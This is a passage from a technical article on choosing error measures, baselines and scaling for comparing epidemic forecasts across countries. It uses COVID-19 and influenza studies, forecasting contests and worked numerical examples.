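A fairer baseline assumes that new cases continue at their latest rate. If the last reported total is $C_0$ and new cases have recently averaged $d$ a day, it predicts a total of $C_0 + hd$ after $h$ days. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (2021) used a baseline of this kind, which predicted the same number of new cases as in the past week. Averaging over a week is safer than using the last day alone, because reported cases often drop on Sundays.

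Suppose a country has had a steady 1,000 new cases a day, and cases then start to grow by 3% a day. A model predicts growth of 6%. After 14 days, the results are:

| Forecast | New cases predicted | Error in the total |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last total | 0 | 17,599 |
| Repeat the latest daily increase | 14,000 | 3,599 |
| Model with 6% growth | 22,276 | 4,677 |

The model's error is 73% smaller than the first baseline's but 30% larger than the second's. Reporting only the first comparison would make a poor model look good.

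MASE has a related weakness when calculated on cumulative totals, because its divisor is then the average number of new cases a day since the training data began. If Yu and colleagues' data started in late January 2020, their LSTM's MASE was about 0.6 in the United States and 0.14 in Australia, but between 11 and 17 in Thailand, where new cases had averaged fewer than 20 a day before the December outbreak. Australia's figure is low because its average includes earlier waves, so past cases make its forecast look more accurate, as they do in MAPE.

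### How often epidemic models beat a baseline

Bhatia, Parag and colleagues (2023), in *Retrospective evaluation of real-time estimates of global COVID-19 transmission trends*, compared their forecasts with simple baselines in 81 countries. Every week from March to November 2020, they combined three models to forecast daily COVID-19 deaths for the week ahead. One baseline, which they call the null model, predicted that daily deaths would equal their average over the last 10 days. The other extended a straight line fitted to those 10 days.

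The results depended on the phase of the epidemic, which the researchers classified from the models' own estimates of transmission. Their forecasts had a smaller error than the null model in 74.4% of the weeks when an epidemic was definitely growing and 76.8% of those when it was definitely shrinking. But the null model did better in 69.3% of the weeks classed as "likely growing" and 75.3% of those where the direction was unclear. The researchers point out that assuming no change naturally works well when little is changing. These percentages show how often each forecast had the smaller error, but not how large the differences were.

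In the countries and weeks where the null model, an average of the last 10 days, was more accurate than the forecasts, the forecasts' mean relative error was still only 0.50, against 0.4 overall. Bhatia and colleagues present this as reassuring, but the relative error alone would not show a reader that the null model was more accurate.

The largest comparison comes from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly forecasts from many research teams. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer et al., 2022) examined 28 models that forecast deaths one to four weeks ahead between April 2020 and October 2021. The baseline was one of the 28, and its central forecast repeated the previous week's deaths. Eighteen of the other 27 models had a lower weighted interval score (WIS) than the baseline across the 50 states. An ensemble that combined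 the teams' forecasts did best, with a relative WIS of 0.61 and a relative mean absolute error of 0.66.

As in Thailand, the baseline was harder to beat at short horizons. Eleven models had a lower average WIS than the baseline one week ahead, and 19 did four weeks ahead. The baseline's score rose from 35.8 to 70.1 between those horizons, so more models beat it at four weeks mainly because its accuracy fell faster than theirs.

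A few large errors can still dominate a relative score. Cramer and colleagues ordered 28 models by how well they avoided low ranks on individual forecasts, and the model with the worst relative WIS, 3.17, came eighth. It was usually competitive, so occasional very large errors must have caused its poor score.

Results from one season may not hold in the next. According to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024), 6 of 23 models beat the baseline in forecasting US influenza hospital admissions in 2021–22, and 12 of 18 did in 2022–23.

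### The baseline is easier to beat in some places

Cramer and colleagues' ensemble beat the baseline in every location, but by very different margins. Its relative WIS was 0.4 in New York, New Jersey and Indiana, and 0.9 in Vermont, Guam and the US Virgin Islands, the three places with the fewest deaths. This is probably partly because chance variation leaves less room to improve on the baseline where counts are small.

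Suppose the expected count rises by 20% from one week to the next and actual counts follow a Poisson distribution. An ideal forecaster knows next week's expected count, $1.2\mu$, and has an RMSE of $\sqrt{1.2\mu}$. Repeating this week's count adds that count's own random variation and misses the increase, so its RMSE is $\sqrt{2.2\mu + 0.04\mu^2}$. The best possible relative RMSE is therefore:

| Expected count this week | Ideal forecast | Repeating the last count | Ratio |
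|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 11 | 25 | 0.44 |
| 10,000 | 110 | 2,005 | 0.05 |

No forecaster could expect a ratio below 0.68 in the smallest place. Real counts vary more than Poisson counts, which also limits forecasters in large places and makes the difference between small and large places less extreme. Even so, a ratio of 0.9 in Vermont may reflect more of the possible improvement than it appears to.

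White and León found that comparison with a baseline removes only part of the difference in forecasting difficulty between places. In their study of US hospital admissions, the ensemble's skill relative to the baseline was significantly better where the admissions series was more regular. This held for both COVID-19 and influenza, in both seasons.

The result can depend heavily on the choice of baseline. *Mind the Baseline* (2025) tested ten baselines on forecasts from COVID-19 and influenza hubs. The share of influenza models that beat the baseline ranged from 10% to 93% across baselines, and no baseline met all of the paper's criteria for a good one. Some baselines also changed the ranking of the models considerably. This can happen when evaluators average the ratios of model error to baseline error over several places, because the baseline determines how much each place counts. It cannot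 happen on a single series, where every model's error is divided by the same number.

The EPIFORGE reporting guidelines, published in *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research* (2020), recommend that modellers compare their results with a benchmark where possible and justify their choice of benchmark. Reporting at least two baselines would be sensible when comparing countries, because a forecast that repeats the last value is hard to beat in a stable epidemic but easy to beat in a seasonal decline.

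### Averaging ratios over countries

A model that has half the baseline's error in one country and twice its error in another is, on balance, neither better nor worse than the baseline. But the ordinary average of 0.5 and 2 is 1.25, which makes the model look 25% worse. If we divide the baseline's error by the model's instead, the ratios become 2 and 0.5, and their average is still 1.25, which makes the baseline look 25% worse. The geometric mean, $\sqrt{0.5 \times 2} = 1$, is the same whichever forecast's error is the denominator.

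Davydenko and Fildes (2016), in *Forecast Error Measures*, therefore criticise the usual practice of averaging MASE arithmetically over series, which favours the benchmark. They recommend a geometric mean of relative MAEs instead. If $r_i$ is the relative MAE in country $i$ and $n_i$ the number of forecasts there, it is

$$\exp\left(\frac{\sum_i n_i \ln r_i}{\sum_i n_i}\right).$$

The geometric mean also reduces the influence of extreme ratios. If a model has a ratio of 0.8 in nine countries and 50 in a tenth, the arithmetic mean is 5.7 and the geometric mean is 1.2. The tenth country's ratio still pulls the geometric mean above 1, although the other nine are below 1. Davydenko and Fildes suggest leaving out the highest and lowest 5% when there are many series with such extremes.

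Averaging the errors over countries before dividing by the baseline's average gives a different result from averaging the countries' ratios. Suppose a model has a mean absolute error (MAE) of 900 in a large country, where the baseline has 1,000, and 30 in a small one, where the baseline has 10. The ratio of the average errors is 0.92, so the model seems better than the baseline. The geometric mean of the two ratios, 0.9 and 3, is 1.64, so it seems worse. Although the first figure has no units, the large country determines it almost entirely. Cramer and colleagues left the national forecasts out of their overall scores for this reason.

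### When models forecast different countries

Teams often forecast only some countries, so a model can look good because it covers places where the baseline does badly. Suppose the baseline has an error of 100 in each of two countries. Model A has errors of 100 and 50. Model C forecasts only the second country, with an error of 60. Model A's relative error is 150/200 = 0.75 and model C's is 60/100 = 0.60, although A was more accurate in the only country that both forecast.

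Pairwise comparison corrects for this. As Bosse and colleagues describe it, the evaluator takes every pair of models, finds the forecasts that both made, and divides one model's score on them by the other's. Each model's relative skill is the geometric mean of its ratios. Dividing by the baseline's relative skill then gives the baseline a value of 1. With each model's ratio of 1 to itself included, the example works out as follows:

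| | Against A | Against C | Against the baseline | Geometric mean | Divided by the baseline's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Model C | 1.20 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Baseline | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1 | 1.30 | 1 |

Model A now ranks first. If all the models had forecast the same countries, the last column would be the ordinary relative error. The correction makes a model's result depend on which other models took part. It also requires enough overlap between the models' forecasts, and Cramer and colleagues accepted only models that had made complete forecasts for at least 25 locations in at least 60% of the weeks. The correction takes the geometric mean over competing models, so large countries still dominate each ratio unless the evaluator calculates the ratios separately for each country.

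### An incentive to stay close to the baseline

A score is proper if forecasters get the best expected result by reporting what they believe. Skill scores do not strictly meet this condition, because the baseline's error also depends on the outcome the forecaster is trying to predict.

Suppose last week's count was 100, and a forecaster thinks next week's will be 110 with a probability of 40% or 200 with a probability of 60%. A forecast of 200 has the lowest expected absolute error, at 36, compared with 54 for a forecast of 110. A baseline that repeats last week's 100 will be wrong by 10 in the first case and by 100 in the second. If each forecast's error is divided by the baseline's error, the expected ratio is 0.4 × 90/10 = 3.6 for a forecast of 200 and 0.6 × 90/100 = 0.54 for a forecast of 110. The forecaster therefore scores better on this ratio by predicting the small rise, even though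 the large one is more likely.

This example exaggerates the problem because it divides the error of a single forecast. When evaluators average over hundreds of forecasts before dividing, one outcome hardly changes the baseline's average error, and the incentive almost disappears. Bosse and colleagues acknowledge that skill scores are strictly speaking improper, but describe their use as established practice and "considered largely unproblematic". MASE does not create this incentive, because its divisor is fixed before the forecast is made.

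## What changes when errors are measured on a logarithmic scale?

On a logarithmic scale, an error depends on the factor by which a forecast missed. A forecast of twice the true number gets almost the same penalty in a country with 1,000 cases as in one with a million. For forecasts of new cases, this removes most of the effect of a country's case count on the error. Equal overestimates and underestimates of the growth rate also get the same penalty. For forecasts of running totals, the error still shrinks as past cases accumulate, even on a logarithmic scale.

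### From cases to factors

The root mean squared logarithmic error (RMSLE) is RMSE calculated on the logarithms of the counts. Evaluators usually add one to every count first, because zero has no logarithm:

$$\text{RMSLE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(\ln(\hat{y}_i + 1) - \ln(y_i + 1)\bigr)^2}$$

If 1,000 people fall ill and the forecast was 2,000, the log error is $\ln(2{,}001/1{,}001) = 0.6926$. If a million fall ill and the forecast was two million, the log error is almost the same, 0.6931, although the error in cases is a million instead of 1,000. Raising $e$ to the power of an RMSLE gives the typical factor by which the forecasts missed, so an RMSLE of 0.69 corresponds to a factor of about two.

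For the five-day example from the first section, the RMSLE is 0.097, or about 10%. The fifth day, when the forecast was 600 and the count was 500, accounts for 71% of the total squared log error, compared with 96% of the total squared error in cases.

Bosse and colleagues explain why small log errors look like percentages. The difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of their ratio, and $\ln(x)$ is close to $x - 1$ when $x$ is close to 1, so

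$$|\ln\hat{y} - \ln y| = \left|\ln\frac{\hat{y}}{y}\right| \approx \left|\frac{\hat{y}}{y} - 1\right| = \frac{|\hat{y} - y|}{y}.$$

The right-hand side is the absolute percentage error, written as a fraction. For larger misses, the log error differs from the absolute percentage error and is closer to the symmetric percentage error (sMAPE). The table gives all three measures for a true count of 1,000, calculated without adding one to the counts.

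| Forecast | Percentage error | sMAPE | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 10% | 9.5% | 0.095 |
| 2,000 | 100% | 67% | 0.69 |
| 500 | 50% | 67% | 0.69 |
| 10,000 | 900% | 164% | 2.30 |
| 100 | 90% | 164% | 2.30 |

Unlike sMAPE, which cannot exceed 200%, the log error has no upper limit, so a forecast 1,000 times too high still scores worse than one 100 times too high.

RMSLE penalises an underestimate more than an overestimate that misses by the same number of cases. With a true count of 1,000, a forecast of 500 has a log error of 0.69, while a forecast of 1,500 has a log error of 0.41. Forecasts that are wrong by the same factor get the same penalty whether they are too low or too high. Some modellers choose RMSLE because they believe it penalises underestimates more. *Spatio-temporal stochastic graph-based learning for infectious disease forecasting* (Sotomayor Valenzuela, Cramb and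 Wraith, 2026) describes the measure this way and uses it to train a neural network on weekly cases in 3,218 US counties.

The choice of scale also changes which forecast has the best expected score. Under RMSLE, it is the forecast whose logarithm equals the mean of the logarithms of the possible outcomes. For the lognormal distribution in the section on percentage errors, this is almost exactly the median, 1,000, so RMSLE doesn't give forecasters an incentive to report 779, as MAPE does. But the best forecast under RMSLE isn't always the median. In the first section's example of an outbreak that will bring either 100 or 1,100 cases, it is 127, between the median of 100 and the mean of 200. Under the mean absolute log error, the best forecast is always the median, because taking logarithms doesn't change which outcome is in the middle.

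### The error in the growth rate

Suppose new cases start at $y_0$ and grow at an average daily rate $r$ for $t$ days, while the forecaster expects an average rate of $\hat{r}$. Then

$$|\ln\hat{y}_t - \ln y_t| = |\ln(y_0e^{\hat{r}t}) - \ln(y_0e^{rt})| = t\,|\hat{r} - r|.$$

The log error is the forecast horizon multiplied by the error in the average growth rate. This holds even if the true rate changes from day to day, because only its average over the horizon matters.

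A daily growth rate that is 0.02 too high or too low gives a log error of 0.28 after 14 days. The overestimate has the larger error when measured in cases, as the second section showed, because an exponential curve gets steeper as it rises. On a logarithmic scale, exponential growth is a straight line, so the two forecasts are equally far from the true value.

*Backtesting the predictability of COVID-19* (Gordeev, Singer and colleagues, 2020) uses RMSLE on the grounds that most models of confirmed cases assume exponential growth, and that RMSE and MAE heavily penalise overestimates of such growth.

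Because log errors grow with the horizon, an evaluator should compare countries at the same horizon or divide each log error by its number of days. A log error of 0.28 after two weeks and one of 0.56 after four weeks come from the same error in the growth rate. The formula holds only if the forecaster started from the right count. If the authorities later raise the starting count and all subsequent counts by 10%, a forecaster who predicted the growth rate perfectly still has a log error of 0.095 at every horizon.

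A logarithmic scale also changes how much each phase of an epidemic contributes to the score. In the earlier example of ten quiet weeks and ten peak weeks with the same percentage error, the quiet weeks contributed one part in 10,000 to the sum of squares. On a logarithmic scale, they contribute half. Bosse and colleagues saw this effect in two-week-ahead forecasts for Germany. Failing to predict the rise from low numbers in July 2021 added little to the score in cases, but much more on the log scale. Predicting further increases after cases had begun to fall from a peak added a lot to the score in cases, but much less on the log scale.

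### When the expected score no longer depends on size

Even a perfect forecaster makes random errors, so a transformation treats countries equally only if it makes these errors the same size in every country. Whether logarithms do this depends on how the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the count grows with its mean $\mu$.

Near $\mu$, a small change in the count changes its logarithm by about $1/\mu$ times as much, and its square root by about $1/(2\sqrt{\mu})$ times as much. The standard deviations on the new scales are therefore approximately

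$$\text{SD}(\ln y) \approx \frac{\sigma}{\mu} \qquad \text{SD}(\sqrt{y}) \approx \frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt{\mu}}.$$

If $\sigma$ is a fixed fraction of $\mu$, the first expression is constant, so taking logarithms removes the effect of size. If the variance is proportional to the mean, as for Poisson counts, $\sigma$ is proportional to $\sqrt{\mu}$, and taking square roots removes the effect. Statisticians call these variance-stabilising transformations. The table gives the results of both formulas for Poisson counts and for the negative binomial distribution with $\theta = 10$ from the second section.

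| Expected cases | Poisson, log | Poisson, square root | Negative binomial, log | Negative binomial, square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 16 |

Taking logarithms of Poisson counts would make small countries look much harder to forecast, and taking square roots of negative binomial counts would still let large countries dominate the overall error. The formulas become less accurate when the count is very uncertain, because they treat the transformation as a straight line near the mean.

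Real epidemic forecasts are closer to the negative binomial case. In the European data, where error grew as the count to the power 0.877, Bosse and colleagues found that scores for expected counts of 10 and 100,000 differed by a factor of about two on the log scale and more than ten on the square-root scale. On the log scale, unlike on the square-root scale, small counts had the higher scores, so an average over countries gives small epidemics slightly more influence.

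### How much to add before taking logs

The added constant decides how much very small counts matter. Suppose one country has 5 cases and another 50,000, and both forecasts are twice the true number. If $a$ is the constant, the log errors are $\ln\frac{10+a}{5+a}$ and $\ln\frac{100{,}000+a}{50{,}000+a}$:

| Added constant | Log error, 5 cases | Log error, 50,000 cases | Small country's error as a share of the large one's |
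|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.606 | 0.693 | 87% |
| 10 | 0.288 | 0.693 | 42% |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.683 | 0.7% |

Adding 1,000 hardly changes the large country's error but nearly eliminates the small country's. For counts far below $a$, $\ln(y + a)$ is nearly a straight line, so the log error is approximately the error in cases divided by $a$, or 5/1,000 in the last row. A very large constant therefore weights countries much as absolute error does. When Bosse and colleagues added 101,630 to case counts, ten times the median count, the scores by country closely resembled those without transformation.

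Too small a constant has the opposite effect and exaggerates errors when case counts are near zero. If the forecast is one case and the country reports none, the log error with a constant of 1 is 0.69, the same as for a forecast of 100,000 when 50,000 people fell ill. With a constant of 0.001, the error is 6.9, as if the forecast had been wrong by a factor of 1,000. With that smaller constant, the smallest European countries had the most weight in the average.

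Bosse and colleagues added a constant, $a = 1$, to the counts before taking logarithms. They suggest as a rule of thumb that adding $a$ makes little difference to the logarithm of counts above $5a$ and a negligible difference above $50a$. They recommend plotting each country's average score for several constants and choosing one that gives large and small epidemics the intended weight.

To score quantile forecasts on the log scale, an evaluator can take the logarithm of each quantile and then calculate the weighted interval score as usual, but an interval that reaches down to zero becomes very wide. If the evaluator adds 1 to each value before taking the logarithm, an interval from 0 to 100 cases has a width of 4.6, while one from 50 to 150 has a width of 1.1. Adding 10 instead would reduce the first width to 2.4. The baseline model in the European hub did relatively worse on the log scale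 because some of its central 50% intervals for Germany included zero.

Adding a reasonable constant before taking logarithms doesn't make large negative counts positive. These counts appear when authorities remove duplicates from a daily series, and the evaluator has to correct them or leave them out, as Bosse and colleagues did.

### Take logs before scoring

The evaluator must log-transform the forecast and the observation before calculating the error. Taking the logarithm of each score instead changes what forecasters have an incentive to report, because it exaggerates the benefit of being almost exactly right.

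Suppose next week's count has a 40% chance of being 100, a 30% chance of being 110 and a 30% chance of being 120. The median, 110, has the lowest expected absolute error, both in cases (7, against 9 for a forecast of 100) and on a logarithmic scale (0.064 against 0.083). If the score is instead the logarithm of one plus the absolute error in cases, the expected score is 1.68 for a forecast of 110 and 1.63 for a forecast of 100. The forecaster then does better by forecasting the most likely value, 100, even though the count has a 60% chance of being higher.

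Bosse and colleagues show the same effect for forecasts that express uncertainty. In their simulation, the logarithm of the outcome had a standard deviation of 1. Forecasters who reported that value got the best expected score, both on the original scale and when forecasts and outcomes were logged before scoring. When the scores themselves were logged instead, the best value to report was 0.9, so the score rewarded overconfidence.

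Under the same rule, an evaluator may also divide forecasts and observations by the population or by the last count known on the forecast date, because neither divisor depends on the forecast or the outcome. Dividing by the outcome itself, however, creates the same incentive to underestimate as MAPE.

### Running totals still look easier over time

If a country has $C_0$ past cases, $N$ people then fall ill and the forecast was $\hat{N}$, the log error of the new total is

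$$\left|\ln\frac{C_0 + \hat{N}}{C_0 + N}\right| \approx \frac{|\hat{N} - N|}{C_0 + N}.$$

The approximation holds when the error is small compared with the total. Past cases are in the denominator, as they are in the MAPE of a running total. The next table shows a forecast of 28,000 new cases over two weeks when only 14,000 people fell ill.

| Past cases | Log error of the total | Log error of new cases |
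|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 10,000 | 0.460 | 0.693 |
| 100,000 | 0.116 | 0.693 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.014 | 0.693 |

The forecaster is wrong by a factor of two in every row, but the log error of the total falls by 98%. Dividing this error by the horizon doesn't help, because the result is the error in the total's growth rate, which can be tiny even when the forecaster is badly wrong about the epidemic. Subtracting the starting total from both the forecast and actual totals before taking logs fixes the problem.

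This arithmetic complicates one of the main findings of Gordeev and colleagues. They refitted two models every day on data from 253 regions and forecast cumulative cases 7 and 28 days ahead. In early March 2020, the RMSLE was near 1.3 at 7 days and 5 at 28 days, equivalent to factors of about 4 and 150. By June, it had fallen to between 0.1 and 0.2 at 7 days and about 0.5 at 28 days. They also found lower errors in regions with more confirmed cases, and attributed the improvement to the growing amount of data.

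More data probably helped, especially in March, but the error of the baseline, which repeated the last total, fell at the same time. The baseline has no parameters, so it cannot learn from more data. Its log error is the growth of the total over the forecast horizon, which falls as past cases accumulate and as epidemics slow down. A comparison with the baseline is therefore better evidence of learning than the fall in RMSLE. One of the models, which followed people from infection to recovery or death, did worse than the baseline in regions with very few cases and clearly better once a region had 1,000 cases.

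### Three contests that scored running totals

In spring 2020, several organisations invited data scientists to forecast COVID-19 around the world, and their scoring rules gave countries very different weights. Zindi's *AI4D Predict the Global Spread of COVID-19* (2020) scored forecasts of each country's cumulative deaths by mean absolute error. The final ranking depended on deaths reported between 19 April, when entries closed, and 8 June. Zindi chose deaths because reported infections depend on the availability of tests, which varies between countries, but the score still depends mainly on countries with many deaths.

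The Russian bank Sberbank ran a contest to forecast cumulative cases and deaths, scored by mean absolute logarithmic error, with one added to each number and logarithms to base 10. On that scale, a forecast wrong by a factor of ten has an error of about 1, and one wrong by a factor of two has an error of about 0.30. RMSLE uses natural logarithms, which give values 2.3 times as large for the same miss, so a reader needs to know the base before comparing published log errors.

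Kaggle, a large platform for data-science contests, held five rounds of a forecasting contest. *DSBench* (2024), a benchmark for AI systems that do data science, reproduces the rules of an early round. Contestants forecast cumulative cases and deaths, and Kaggle averaged the RMSLE for cases and the RMSLE for deaths. Averaging the two makes sense on a log scale, but with raw counts the errors in cases would swamp the errors in deaths. Gordeev and colleagues, at least one of whom finished in the top five in every round, cite the first four rounds as the precedent for applying RMSLE to cumulative totals.

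To see how the three rules differ, suppose the forecast is 10% too high for a large country with 100,000 deaths and twice the true number for a small country with 100 deaths.

| Rule | Error, large country | Error, small country | Large country's share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zindi: mean absolute error | 10,000 | 100 | 99% |
| Sberbank: mean absolute log error | 0.041 | 0.299 | 12% |
| Kaggle, early rounds: RMSLE | 0.095 | 0.688 | 2% of the squared error |

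A contestant could almost ignore the small country under Zindi's rule, but would gain almost nothing from improving the large country's forecast under Kaggle's. RMSLE gives more weight than Sberbank's measure to forecasts that miss by a large factor, because it squares the log errors.

Kaggle changed its scoring rule in the fifth round. Contestants had to give three quantiles (5%, 50% and 95%), which Kaggle scored with a weighted pinball loss, according to *Covid-19 全球性预测*, a Chinese student project on that round by 杜, 聂 and colleagues. This loss multiplies the error by the quantile's level if the forecast was too low, and by one minus that level if it was too high. For the 95% quantile, an underestimate is penalized 19 times as heavily as an overestimate of the same size. For the median, the loss is half the absolute error.

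The project's data also appear to be daily counts instead of running totals, since one entry is −10,034. The change removed the effect of past cases but brought back the effect of size, because pinball loss is in units of cases. Kaggle's weights did little to offset this. The values that 杜 and colleagues list match 1/ln(population + 1), with ten times that weight for deaths. The weight per case was therefore less than five times as high for the smallest place in the data, with 86 inhabitants, as for the largest, with 1.4 billion.

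### Log errors in 251 regions

*Predictive accuracy of a hierarchical logistic model of cumulative SARS-CoV-2 case growth* (Kriston, 2020) used log errors to test one model across 251 countries and administrative regions. The model fitted an S-shaped curve to each region's cumulative cases up to 29 March 2020. It assumed that the curves were similar, so data from other regions helped estimate the curve for regions with little data. Kriston then compared the model's forecasts with the totals reported two weeks, one month and two months later.

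The second column below gives the RMSE of the logged totals, with no constant added before taking logs, and the third gives the same error as a multiplicative factor. The last column is calculated from the shares of regions where the forecast was more than three times too high or too low.

| Horizon | RMSE in logs | As a factor | MAPE | Regions within a factor of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 0.900 | 2.5 | 109% | 80% |
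| One month | 1.393 | 4.0 | 213% | 61% |
| Two months | 1.958 | 7.1 | 425% | 52% |

Kriston describes the two-week accuracy as very high in nearly all regions, which is generous for forecasts that were typically off by a factor of 2.5. The R² of 0.98 is weak evidence of accuracy because the totals already ranged from 1 to 140,886 on the forecast date, and a 2.5-fold error is small beside such differences. Starting each forecast from the known total would also have avoided part of the error. On 29 March itself, the fitted curves were typically about a third below the reported totals, with an RMSE in logs of 0.640.

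The paper's formula for this RMSE leaves out the division by the number of regions, but the published results must include it. Belgium's log error at two weeks was −1.274. Without the division, that error alone would have put the RMSE above 0.900.

Kriston also lists not adjusting case counts for population as a limitation. Dividing both the forecasts and the reported totals by population would not have changed the log errors, because population cancels in the ratio of forecast to reported total. The adjustment could have affected the fitting of the model, which assumed that regions had similar curves.

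Large underestimates are easier to see as logarithmic errors than as percentage errors. Among regions with at least 10,000 cases after two months, the largest underestimate was for Bangladesh, where the forecast was about 440 times too low (a log error of −6.10). The largest overestimate was for Austria, where the forecast was four times too high (a log error of 1.40). As percentage errors, these are 99.8% and 305%, so under MAPE the forecast for Bangladesh would score three times better than the one for Austria.

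## Does the choice of measure change which model wins?

The choice of measure sometimes changes which model wins. A model that is clearly better than its rivals usually stays first under any reasonable measure, but the order of the others can change a lot. In a benchmark of 15 models on 40 epidemic datasets, the same two models took the top two places under RMSE, MAE, MASE and sMAPE, while another ranked fourth under MAE and eleventh under MASE. Measures for forecasts that give a range of outcomes can also give conflicting rankings.

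### Scoring a range of outcomes

A quantile forecast gives several numbers for the same week. For example, the forecaster thinks the count has a 5% chance of falling below the 5% quantile. The 50% quantile is the median, and the 5% and 95% quantiles bound a central 90% prediction interval. The US and European COVID-19 forecast hubs asked for up to 23 quantiles per target.

Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain how to score such forecasts. Take an interval from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the outcome $y$ with probability $1-\alpha$. Its interval score is its width plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside:

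$$\text{IS}_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\times(\text{distance from } y \text{ to the interval}).$$

Each case outside a 90% interval ($\alpha = 0.1$) costs 20 points, and each case outside a 50% interval costs 4. The weighted interval score (WIS) combines $K$ intervals with the error of the median $m$:

$$\text{WIS} = \frac{1}{K+\frac{1}{2}}\left(\frac{1}{2}|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\text{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right).$$

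Suppose a forecaster gives a median of 100 cases, a 50% interval from 80 to 130 and a 90% interval from 50 to 200, and 150 people then fall ill. The median is off by 50. The outcome is 20 cases above the 50% interval, so that interval scores its width plus a penalty, 50 + 4 × 20 = 130. The 90% interval contains the outcome, so its score is just its width, 150. The WIS is (0.5 × 50 + 0.25 × 130 + 0.05 × 150) / 2.5 = 26. Of these 26 points, 8 come from the widths of the intervals and 18 from predicting too few cases. The table shows this result and those for two other outcomes.

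| Cases that occurred | Absolute error of the median | WIS |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 8 |
| 150 | 50 | 26 |
| 250 | 150 | 106 |

An uncertain forecast receives a small penalty even when its median is exactly right, but when the median is far off, the penalty is smaller than the absolute error.

If a forecaster is certain and gives the same number $m$ for every quantile, each interval has zero width and a score of $(2/\alpha)|y-m|$. The weight $\alpha/2$ cancels the factor $2/\alpha$, so the WIS equals the absolute error, $|y-m|$. In this sense WIS generalises absolute error, and it is also measured in cases. If every number in the example were 100 times as large, the WIS would be 2,600. An average WIS over countries therefore depends mostly on the largest epidemics, as an average MAE does. Bracher and colleagues add that long horizons can dominate an average in the same way, especially for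 running totals, and advise looking at each horizon separately.

### Two proper scores can disagree

WIS and the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the outcome, are both proper scores. Under either one, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they actually believe, but the two scores can still rank forecasts differently.

Bracher and colleagues compare two negative binomial forecasts of a count that turned out to be 190. F has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, and G has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. F has the better logarithmic score (−9.37 against −9.69, where higher is better), because its longer tail gave 190 a slightly higher probability. G has the better WIS (87.8 against 103.9, where lower is better), because its quantiles were closer to 190. If the count were of hospital beds needed, a planner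 who prepared for the 95% quantile would have had 128 beds under G and 118 under F. Both are far too few, but G would have been more useful.

With the logarithmic score, an evaluator comparing countries doesn't have to choose between scoring counts and scoring their logarithms. Bosse and colleagues point out that the difference between two models' scores is the same either way. But a few quantiles aren't enough to calculate the score, and a forecast that gave the outcome a probability of zero gets an infinitely bad one. Organisers of US influenza forecasting contests avoided infinite scores by cutting the score off at −10, which made it improper.

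### A scaled score for whole distributions

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which WIS approximates, uses the whole forecast distribution. If $X$ and $X'$ are two independent random draws from the forecast, it equals

$$\text{CRPS} = E|X-y| - \frac{1}{2}E|X-X'|,$$

where $E$ means the average over many draws. The first term is the typical distance between the forecast and the outcome, and $E|X-X'|$ measures how spread out the forecast is. Bolin and Wallin propose a scaled version, the SCRPS. With the sign reversed so that lower is better, as for CRPS, it is

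$$\text{SCRPS} = \frac{E|X-y|}{E|X-X'|} + \frac{1}{2}\ln E|X-X'|.$$

The first term divides the miss by the forecast's own spread. On its own, it would favour vague forecasts, because a wide spread makes any miss look small, so the second term adds a penalty for spread. Bolin and Wallin prove that the combination is proper and locally scale invariant, which means that a small mistake of the same relative size is penalised equally in a large country and a small one.

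The next table compares two forecasters. Both use normal distributions with a standard deviation of 10 cases in a small country and 1,000 in a large one. Forecaster A's mean is one standard deviation from the outcome, and forecaster B's is two.

| | CRPS, small country | CRPS, large country | SCRPS, small country | SCRPS, large country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 6.0 | 602 | 2.25 | 4.55 |
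| Forecaster B | 14.5 | 1,453 | 3.00 | 5.30 |
| Difference | 8.5 | 850 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A model that forecast like A in the large country and like B in the small one would have a much better average CRPS than a model that did the reverse (308 against 729), but the two would tie on SCRPS.

Bosse and colleagues object that SCRPS is hard to interpret. A value of 4.55 is neither a number of cases nor a percentage. Counting cases in thousands would lower every SCRPS by 3.45, so only differences between models are meaningful. Dividing a model's SCRPS by a baseline's therefore doesn't make sense, though it does with WIS. SCRPS also can't score point forecasts, because their spread is zero. Bosse and colleagues prefer CRPS or WIS on the log scale, which people can read as a relative error.

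### When a new measure can change the winner

If one model has the smaller error in every country, it wins no matter how much weight each country gets, and changing the weights affects only the margin. The winner can change only if each model has the smaller error in at least one country.

Suppose model A is wrong by 20% in a country with 100,000 cases and by 40% in one with 1,000, while model B is wrong by 25% and 30%. Model A has the lower MAE, 10,200 cases against 12,650, but model B has the lower average percentage error, 27.5% against 30%. If model B's error in the small country were 45% instead, model A would win on both measures, though by different margins.

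Tabataba and colleagues compared six methods of forecasting the 2013–14 influenza season in ten US regions. They used six error measures to score forecasts of eight features of the epidemic curve, such as the height and week of the peak. The measures often ranked the methods differently, even for a single feature, and no method was best for every feature. The best method for a given feature could also change during the season. However, all six methods were versions of the same simulation model, and methods with similar accuracy change rank easily.

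Their solution is a consensus ranking, which combines a model's ranks under several measures. This avoids relying on one measure, but the result depends on which measures the evaluator includes. Including two that nearly always rank models the same way, such as RMSE and MAE, in effect counts the same ranking twice. A model also gets the same rank whether it loses narrowly or badly.

### Seven European models on two scales

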